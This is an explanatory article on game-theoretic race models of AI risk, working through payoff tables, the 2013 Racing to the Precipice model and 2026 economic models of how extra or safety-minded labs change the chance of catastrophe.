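# Formal race models of AI risk: extra competitors and the safety-minded entrant

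## What a race model is, and why a new lab is a hard case

In the study of AI risk, a race model is a game in which several developers compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Unlike in an ordinary commercial race, a careless winner can cause a catastrophe that harms every competitor, including the winner. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put forward the best-known early version, the racing-to-the-precipice model, in 2013. Economists and political scientists have since built others, several of them in 2026. The players are teams, firms or states, and "lab" can mean any of these.

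The models bear on whether people worried about AI risk should start new labs. Such people founded OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and each founding added a competitor. A cautious entrant is a new lab that values avoiding catastrophe, relative to winning, more than the existing labs do. If a cautious entrant wins, it will probably be more careful than another winner would have been. But the existing labs may drop precautions to outrun the new rival, and the entrant may have to drop some of its own to keep up. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

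### A race between two labs

In a simple example, two labs, A and B, can each be careful or fast. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, who still gets some good out of the technology. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A careful lab never causes a catastrophe, while a fast lab that wins causes one with probability 20%. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is fast, it always wins.

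Two careful labs each expect 60, the average of 100 and 20. If A is fast and B is careful, A wins and avoids catastrophe four times in five, so A expects four fifths of 100, or 80, and B expects four fifths of 20, or 16. Two fast labs each expect four fifths of 60, or 48. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| **A fast** | 80, 16 | 48, 48 |

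A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. If B is careful, A gets 60 by being careful and 80 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 16 by being careful and 48 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, whose position is identical. In the equilibrium, both labs are fast and get 48 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

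Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a table of this shape, in order to dispute it. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. That is right for finding the equilibrium, but the order itself depends on how dangerous speed is. Raise the danger from 20% to 50%, leave everything else alone, and the table becomes:

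| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A fast** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A now does best by matching B. It gets 60 rather than 50 by being careful when B is careful, and 30 rather than 10 by being fast when B is fast. There are two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast, and both labs prefer the careful one. Only doubt about each other keeps them from it. This game is called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

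Let *p* be the chance that a fast winner causes a catastrophe, and let *e* be enmity, meaning how much a lab minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a catastrophe). A rival's safe win is then worth 100(1 − *e*), so *e* is 0.8 in both tables. If both labs are careful, each expects 100(1 − *e*/2), and a lab that is fast alone expects 100(1 − *p*). A lab therefore does better by going fast against a careful rival exactly when *p* is less than *e*/2. With these numbers, one game turns into the other at a danger of 40%.

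People disagree about which table fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma because the dangers of racing, from war to loss of control, are so high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model of two states that produces either a forced race or a trust game, depending mainly on how bad a catastrophe is and how far apart the states are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar progression in a game that runs over time. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is.

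It matters which game the labs are in, because trust alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a lab goes fast even if it is certain its rival will be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, which is the easier problem.

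Statements by the labs' leaders do not settle the question. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but called an enforceable agreement very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. That may be right, but labs in the first table would also welcome a pause that bound everyone, since they would get 60 instead of 48 there too, even though each would break the pause if it could.

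### The parts that models vary

Most models replace the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each of two states has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it would be with no precautions. Each picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology causes no catastrophe if it wins. Its performance in the race is *c* − *s*, so raising safety lowers performance by the same amount. A lab with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 performs at 0.3, while a weaker rival with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 performs at 0.4 and is ahead because it is less careful.

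Race models also differ in the prize. Emery-Xu et al. set a safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 minus enmity, which is the scheme of the two tables on a smaller scale. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every lab has a business that it keeps as long as no catastrophe happens, so even a lab that never wins has something to lose. Only the winner also gets a commercial prize.

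Being ahead need not mean winning. A contest success function is a formula that turns the labs' relative performance into each one's chance of winning, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the main kinds. In the ratio form, with performances *x* and *y*, the first lab's chance is

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lab that performs at 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time if *m* is 1, and 77% of the time if *m* is 3. In the difference form the chance depends on the gap between the labs:

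1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*x* − *y*))).

Gan measures the gap in months and sets *m* at 0.075 per month. A lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so in a race between two labs the leader wins about 71% of the time. In both forms, every lab is equally likely to win when decisiveness is zero, and the better performer's chance of winning approaches certainty as decisiveness grows without limit. The 2013 model assumes that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness where researchers are still searching for an approach that works.

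The choice of formula can determine in advance whether a model allows mutual restraint. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) considers two rivals who each spend nothing on a contest and split the prize. Under the ratio form, this is not an equilibrium, because even the smallest spending by one side raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference form, a small amount of spending raises that chance only slightly. Hirshleifer showed that both sides spending nothing is an equilibrium under this form when the prize is 100 and *m* is 0.04.

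Models that run over time also need a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − exp(−*H*). In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, a probability of about 11%.

A lab that speeds up bears only part of the hazard it creates. Suppose three labs each have 100 at stake, and one can speed up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Together they expect to lose 3, but the lab that speeds up expects to lose only 1. If speed is worth 2 to that lab, it goes ahead, and unless its rivals gain something too, the labs as a group are worse off. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the hazard that the lab ignores. People outside the industry could also lose, but the labs in Gan's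 model ignore those losses.

If restraint by one lab leads its rivals to show more restraint, economists call the labs' choices strategic complements. The trust game is an example. If restraint by one lab leads the others to show less, the choices are strategic substitutes. That could happen if a lab saw a rival slow down, judged the whole race safer as a result, and sped up. A cautious entrant therefore helps more when the labs' choices are complements than when they are substitutes.

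### Three ways to add up the danger

Models also differ over whose carelessness counts, and for a new lab this may matter more than anything discussed so far. Suppose lab X would cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, lab Y with probability 5%, and a much more careful newcomer, Z, with probability 1%. Suppose too that each lab in the race is equally likely to win, that the dangers are independent, and that X and Y do not react to Z.

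If only the winner matters, the danger is the average across the possible winners, and Z lowers it. Under weakest-link risk, the least careful lab sets the danger, whoever wins, so Z doesn't change it while X is still in the race. If every lab adds its own chance of something going wrong, even a very careful newcomer slightly raises the total danger.

| What sets the danger | X and Y | X, Y and Z |
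|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| The weakest link | 20% | 20% |
| Every lab | 24% | 24.8% |

So the same newcomer can lower the danger, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on one assumption, even if no lab reacts to another. Reactions can also undo a reduction in danger. In the top row, if Z's arrival provoked X into running a danger of more than 31.5% instead of 20%, the race would be more dangerous than it was without Z.

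The assumption also affects how labs behave. In the two tables, where only the winner matters, a lab with a fast rival never gains by being careful, because the rival wins anyway and the danger stays the same. If every fast lab added its own danger, a lab would do better by being careful, even against a fast rival, once that danger passed two thirds.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors first model a race in which only the winner's choices matter, then let the loser's choices count too. They find that the race gets more dangerous the more the loser's choices count. Part of the reason is that safety is a public good, and labs contribute less to it when they can rely on others to contribute. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the hazard. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger at each moment depends on the most advanced lab, so a follower adds none until it takes the lead.

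It is unclear which picture is right for AI, and the answer may change over time. Winning matters most if one system quickly gets far ahead of all the others. If several labs have systems that could each do great harm, a lab can cause a catastrophe without winning the race, much as a Soviet weapons laboratory caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk.

### Patent races, and what a model can establish

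Economists studied how the number of competitors changes a race well before anyone modelled AI races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, asked what degree of competition is best for innovation, using a model in which only the first firm to innovate gets a reward. In that model each firm invests less as rivals are added, though still more than is best for society. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, had firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, instead of committing the whole cost at the start as Loury's do. With that change, each firm invests more as rivals are added. Later authors, including Christopher Harris and John Vickers in the 1980s, let firms observe one another's progress and studied how those that fall behind overtake the leader or become discouraged. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, none of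 these races carried a danger shared by all the firms. AI race models add one, so excessive research, which wastes money in a patent race, can cause a catastrophe in an AI race.

Loury reached the opposite answer from Lee and Wilde, but both answers follow from their stated assumptions. A model can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and comparing models can also show which assumption a result depends on. For example, the 2013 model implied that a race can be more dangerous when labs know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this holds only when the race is highly decisive.

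Algebra cannot establish that a model's assumptions hold. Gan's main calibration, for example, gives full-speed development a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as part of a scenario, not as an estimate. Roussel and colleagues say that equilibrium analysis identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives. It doesn't predict what real labs will do, because a lab may misjudge its rivals or care about things that the payoffs leave out.

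## The original model: more teams and smaller gaps mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the number of competitors, among other factors, affects the danger of a race to build AI. It finds that in most circumstances another lab makes catastrophe more likely. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Economists still use it. Gan, for example, cited it in November 2026 on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

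The model has *n* labs, which the paper calls teams. Each lab's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, regardless of the other labs' capabilities. Each lab picks a safety level *s* and has a score of *c* − *s*, as in the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but here the lab with the highest score always wins.

The payoffs are also the same: 1 for a safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win and 0 for a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that the catastrophe need not be the end of humanity, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every lab with nothing. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmities above 1, at which a lab would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success.

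Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 1, a lab that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible labs. If *μ* is 4, it gains a quarter of that gap.

*Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains why a lab in such a race usually would not drop all precautions. If it won without any, it would take over a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. A lab with no rivals would choose full safety because precautions would not reduce its chance of winning, so all the danger in the model comes from competition.

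The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium and suggests that real labs might reach it gradually, each lowering its safety little by little as the others do the same. How far safety falls depends on what the labs know about capabilities, and the paper works through three cases.

### When no lab knows any capability

In the first case, labs don't know each other's capabilities or even their own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

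Since the labs are all in the same position, they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one lab lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, which changes the result only if the lab would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than *ε*. The chance that the lab's capability falls short of its best rival's by less than *ε* is *ε*/*μ*, wherever the rival's capability lies. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *ε* × *es*/*μ*.

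The cost comes when the lab would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/*n*, and the lab then has a success that is less likely by *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the labs choose full safety. Otherwise the risk of catastrophe is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two labs, 67% for three and 80% for five.

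In this calculation, the number of labs affects only the expected harm to a lab from cutting safety. The chance that a small cut will turn a loss into a win is *ε*/*μ* however many rivals there are. But a lab suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. A lab with four rivals has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system than a lab with one, because another lab will probably win.

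The paper states that extra labs strictly increase the danger in this case. By its own formula, this holds only when *n* is greater than *μ*/*e*. If *μ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, up to eight labs can race at full safety, and danger appears only when a ninth joins.

### When each lab knows only its own

In the second case, a lab knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', and can choose its safety accordingly. The assumption is that a more capable lab always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to destroy some of its capability. The most capable lab therefore wins, and a lab with capability *x* beats all its rivals with probability (*x*/*μ*)^(*n* − 1).

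The balance is the same as before. By cutting its safety by *ε*, a lab overtakes any rival that is very slightly more capable. How much more capable a rival it can overtake depends on how quickly scores rise with capability, which is 1 − *s*′(*x*), where *s*′(*x*) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

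*es*(*x*)(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′(*x*)) = *x*.

A straight line through zero satisfies this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with full safety wherever the formula gives more than 1. Stronger labs are more careful, because they expect to win and so expect to bear the consequences of their own choices. A lab of any given strength is less careful when it has more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5, a lab with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 against one rival and 0.4 against four.

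To get the overall risk, the authors average over the possible capabilities of the winner. The best of *n* labs has an average capability of *μn*/(*n* + 1). As long as *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, even the strongest possible lab falls short of full safety, and the risk is

1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

For larger *μ*, only labs with capabilities below *en* − *e* + 1 take any risk, and the overall risk is

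(*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

### When every capability is public

In the third case, every lab knows every capability, and the key quantity is the capability gap, *Δ*, between the leader and the second-place lab. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. So the follower cuts its safety and overtakes the leader, whose safety level was too high to keep it ahead.

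If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below 0.3, which is worth about 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, so 0.6 is the highest safety level at which the leader can be sure of staying ahead.

In general, a follower that overtakes a leader with safety *s* must itself go down to *s* − *Δ*, while a follower that gives way gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

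*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Labs further back would have to give up even more safety to win, so they do not affect the leader's choice.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out the follower's safety level in this equilibrium. When the gap is smaller than the enmity, it is (1 − *e*)*Δ*/*e*, or 0.3 in the example. This gives the follower exactly the leader's score, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious. The follower's carelessness does it no harm, since it doesn't win.

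Extra labs do their harm in this case by closing the gap. If *n* capabilities fall at random between 0 and *μ*, they divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces, and the pieces have the same average length. The gap between the top two labs is one of the pieces, so on average it is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* at 1, the average lead is a third with two labs, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. As long as *μ* is no more than *e*, the average safety level is the average gap divided by the enmity, and the risk is

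1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

If *μ* is larger than *e*, some leaders are so far ahead that a bigger gap would make them no safer, so the formula has an extra term, (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the three cases give these risks of catastrophe:

| Labs | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
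| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The last two columns are the same because of the numbers chosen. At an enmity of 1, they match whenever *μ* is 1 or less and differ when *μ* is greater than 1.

The race also leaves the labs worse off than if all of them were fully safe. Bova and colleagues give a formula for each lab's expected payoff before it learns its capability. With public information and the same settings, each of two labs expects 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both were fully safe. Each of five labs expects 1/30, compared with 1/5 if all were fully safe. Labs in this model would therefore have strong reasons to want a binding agreement on safety, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and those reasons get stronger as the number of labs grows.

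### The case where extra labs help

With private information, more labs can sometimes lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two labs to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when *μ* is 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when *μ* is 4.

Armstrong and his co-authors explain that when capabilities are private, only labs with low capability take risks, and adding labs makes a low-capability lab less likely to win. With *μ* at 4, the chance that the winner's capability is below 1.5 is 14% with two labs and less than 1% with five.

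Each lab also becomes less careful as rivals are added. To be fully safe, a lab needs a capability above 1.5 in the two-lab race and above 3 in the five-lab race. The winner therefore takes some risk in 24% of five-lab races, compared with 14% of two-lab races. But a five-lab winner that takes a risk is usually a fairly strong lab, and the risk is modest, averaging 17% compared with 33% in two-lab races. Multiplying how often the winner takes a risk by the average size of that risk gives a slightly lower total for five labs.

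Since one effect pulls against the other, the benefit does not last as the field grows. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the paper's formulas give:

| Labs | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 33.9% | 44.0% |

In the private column, adding a third lab lowers the risk, a fourth barely changes it, and each lab after that raises it. With six labs, the risk is higher than with two. In the public column, every extra lab raises the risk.

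The exception also occurs only in races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 0.5, five labs are safer than two only if *μ* is above about 3.8, where the two-lab risk is about 5%. Going from two labs to five at this enmity therefore removes at most about five percentage points of risk, while at a *μ* of 1 it adds 17. Still, the exception shows that even among identical labs, the effect of an extra lab depends on what the labs know about one another.

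### Enmity, skill and information

The paper also varies the other parts of the model. The next table gives the risk with two labs and with five, for two levels of enmity and two values of *μ*.

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |
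| 0.5 | 4 | 0%, 0% | 4.7%, 4.0% | 12%, 27% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk, and neither does a higher *μ*. When capability hardly matters, with *μ* close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every lab to abandon its precautions. In the no-information case, enmity and the number of labs enter the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity exactly offsets doubling the number of labs. This matters when considering a new lab, because its founding might also change how the existing labs feel about one another's success.

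"Racing to the precipice" holds out little hope of changing *μ*, which depends mainly on the technology, though it suggests steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. It is more hopeful about reducing enmity, and proposes building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues later analysed another way to reduce enmity, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) that each lab pledge to give away part of any enormous profits, which would leave less to fight over.

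Of the three information cases, the one in which labs have no information is never the most dangerous and is usually the safest by a wide margin. The paper presents this as an information hazard, a harm caused by the spread of true information. A lab that doesn't know where it stands has an average chance of winning, and so an average stake in its own safety. Once labs learn their positions, weak ones find that they have little to lose by cutting corners, or close rivals find that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

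According to the paper's abstract, danger also increases the more labs know about their own and one another's capabilities. The results in the body show that this depends on how much capability matters. In the second row of the table, public information is safer than private, with a risk of 42% against 56% for two labs. Public information becomes more dangerous than private as capability grows in importance. With private information, a serious risk requires every lab to be weak, since otherwise a strong and careful one wins. As *μ* grows, the chance that every lab is weak falls in proportion to 1/*μ*^*n*. With public information, a serious risk requires only that the top two labs be close together, and the chance of this falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/*μ*. For two labs with an enmity of 0.5, the two risks are equal at a *μ* of about 1.7, and public information is more dangerous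 above that.

The authors accordingly advise labs to share more about their capabilities when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep them secret otherwise. They admit that secrecy can undermine the trust that labs may need to reach an agreement. Later work on less decisive races has also weakened the case for secrecy.

### Merging and dividing labs

Armstrong and his co-authors think the most helpful thing anyone could do about the number of competitors is encourage groups to merge. With no information and both *e* and *μ* at 1, a merger that reduces the number of labs from three to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%, while one that reduces it from ten to nine lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. A merger may also lower enmity, which could reduce the risk further.

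The paper doesn't work through particular mergers, but the public-information formula can be applied to them. If three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the enmity is 1, the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2. If the leader merges with the second lab and the new lab's capability is still 0.9, the nearest rival is 0.5 behind and safety rises to 0.5. If the second and third labs merge instead and the new lab's capability is still 0.7, the leader's safety level stays at 0.2. But if pooling their talent raises their capability to 0.8, the gap halves and the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. A merger between followers can therefore make a race more dangerous even though it removes a competitor.

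In *AI arms race*, an online discussion where Armstrong answered questions about the paper, one participant seems to have had something like the first of these mergers in mind. The participant reasoned that a merged lab would be more capable, and so would lose less by devoting effort to safety, and concluded that people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most AI researchers and buy up the smaller groups. That follows from the model, in which a lone lab is perfectly safe. But the model's only danger is a catastrophe that the lab itself wants to avoid, so it leaves out any other problems a monopoly might have.

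The authors say that dividing labs would be useful only in the very specific situations where more labs lower the risk, and that it would require some way to make sure the divided labs did not remember one another's capabilities. This is hard to do, because people who have just worked in the same organisation know a great deal about each other's work. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two labs that knew only their own capabilities to five would lower the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% if the five also knew only their own, but would raise it to 27% if they knew one another's.

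The same difficulty arises when researchers leave a lab to found a new one. The paper does not discuss this case, but the founders bring some knowledge of their old lab's capabilities, which moves the race towards public information.

### What the results rest on

All of these results assume that the highest score always wins. In their summary *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this unrealistic because research involves luck. Their example is the use of graphite as a neutron moderator, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, discovered this use before Enrico Fermi applied it, but they failed to apply it themselves.

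The assumption matters a great deal in the public case, where a follower that is 0.3 behind in capability can turn certain defeat into certain victory by setting its safety slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's. The leader has to guard against that. If luck also counted, the same cut in safety would only improve the follower's odds, and might not be worth making. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that when luck dominates, labs are perfectly safe whatever they know, and that risk almost always rises as the race becomes more decisive. The 2013 model is the limiting case with no luck, so it probably overstates the danger on this point.

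They also argue that its predictions have failed, since leading AI labs publish results on their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model predicts that labs will be less careful than they would like, which is compatible with a good deal of safety work. For example, with public information, five labs, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the average winner has a safety level of 0.73. A lab's spending on safety also does not reveal *s*, the probability that its system will cause no catastrophe.

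A second assumption, that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, could instead make the risk estimates too low, because it means the losers' carelessness has no effect. In the public case, the follower is always less careful than the leader, and at an enmity of 1 it takes no precautions. If a second-place lab could also do serious harm, for example by testing a dangerous system, the public-information risks above would be too low. Knowing that their choices affected the risk would make some weak labs more careful, as Emery-Xu and his co-authors found, but not by enough to offset the extra danger.

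Each lab also chooses its safety level only once and keeps it to the end. As Fudenberg and Koh note, this leaves out questions about observing rivals and coordinating with them over time. A lab can't slow down to see whether the others follow, or speed up again if they don't. A participant in *AI arms race* objected that a lab's investment in safety might change radically, and might rise a lot if its leaders came to believe that their current or near-term work threatened human survival. The participant therefore doubted that labs become more dangerous by learning their own capabilities. Another pointed out that companies already gain a lot from having the best AI at each stage, so there may be no single finishing line.

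In the same discussion, someone asked whether the model was specific to AI, since it would also fit bioengineering and superweapons. Armstrong agreed that it could describe many problems but suspected that it fits AI more naturally than most. Armstrong argued that a country that comes second in a nuclear arms race may not do so badly, and that if neither side builds the weapons, both end up in much the same position. With AI, the benefits would be huge unless the failure was equally drastic.

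For the question of new labs, the model's most important assumption is that all labs have the same enmity, mind a catastrophe equally, and draw their capabilities from the same range. The third lab that raises the risk from 67% to 75% is therefore no more cautious than the first two. The model also takes the number of labs as given, so no lab can choose to stay out for fear of making the race worse. Armstrong and his co-authors mention that labs could have different levels of enmity, but they do not work that version out. Their results therefore concern an additional lab of the same kind. A later extension of the model let the entrant differ from its rivals.

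## The view that every extra lab raises the risk

Two economic models from 2026 also find that an additional lab of the same kind makes catastrophe more likely. Both use resources that companies actually allocate, such as staff, money and computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among a growing number of firms. Gan gives each lab its own computing power and calculates how much faster they all go when another joins.

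### Dividing a fixed pool

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI could be catastrophic if they develop it unsafely.

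In the main result, fragmentation (a larger number of competing firms) shifts more of the industry's resources into speed, provided the total stays the same. AGI then arrives sooner, and the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI, also rises.

A hypothetical industry with 120 researchers shows how much such a division could matter. If two firms have 60 researchers each and put half of them on safety, each safety team has 30 people. If four firms share the same 120 researchers, and competition leads each firm to keep only a third of its staff on safety, each team has 10. Safety staff falls by a third across the industry, from 60 to 40, but by two thirds at the firm that wins. Even if the four firms kept half their staff on safety, each team would have only 15 people. The loss is therefore worse if the danger depends on the winner's own safety work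 than if it depends on the industry's as a whole.

Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as adding market structure to the static race of 2013. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, a firm expects a loss from achieving AGI but races anyway. This result could not have arisen in the 2013 model, where the worst possible outcome is worth 0, so winning never has a negative expected value.

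According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Suppose, for example, that reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the firm that does it, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 200. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, a firm that reaches AGI expects 60 from the good outcome and −80 from the bad one, or −20 in total, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it with the same danger, a firm that stays out expects −80, while a firm that races with an even chance of winning expects −50.

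With these payoffs, AGI has a positive expected value for the winner as long as the danger is below one third. If the danger would be 25% with two firms and 40% with four, the critical market size is between two and four. An extra firm can therefore raise the danger above one third, so that even the winner expects to lose from AGI.

According to the Harris account, this may help explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, and why they might ask for regulation that binds everyone. This is possible, but the behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed its critical size. Leaders might do the same if they thought AGI had a large positive expected value but also a real chance of going wrong, or if they thought their rivals were more dangerous.

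When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on conditional risk depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. With few firms, the extra resources lower the conditional risk, because a firm under moderate pressure can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical size, they raise it, probably because a firm there doesn't want AGI for its own sake and spends mainly to avoid losing to its rivals, so more resources intensify the contest.

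This complicates the case for restricting computing power. In an industry with few firms, a restriction would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous when it came. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. An extra lab could therefore also do harm by taking the industry past the point at which such support helps. But the paper finds that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments.

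### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model quantifies the effect of an extra lab, and in it speed is dangerous for a different reason. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that speeds up therefore takes compute from its customers rather than from safety research, but it has less time to learn.

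Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage of development less dangerous. In the main calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also adds risk, because a slower lab spends longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan assumes that half of the hazard at full speed comes from having such systems in use. The other half comes from training more capable ones, which adds hazard with each step forward, however long the step takes.

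The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. If *H*(*x*) is the total hazard when a lab spends a share *x* of its compute on capability research, and *τ*(*x*) is the number of months saved per unit increase in that share, then

*V*(*x*) = *H*′(*x*)/*τ*(*x*).

For labs that spend half their compute on research, a month's delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure. The net reduction, using unrounded figures, is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. This is the fall in the total hazard, not in the probability of catastrophe, which would fall from 75% to about 73% if the total hazard started at 1.39.

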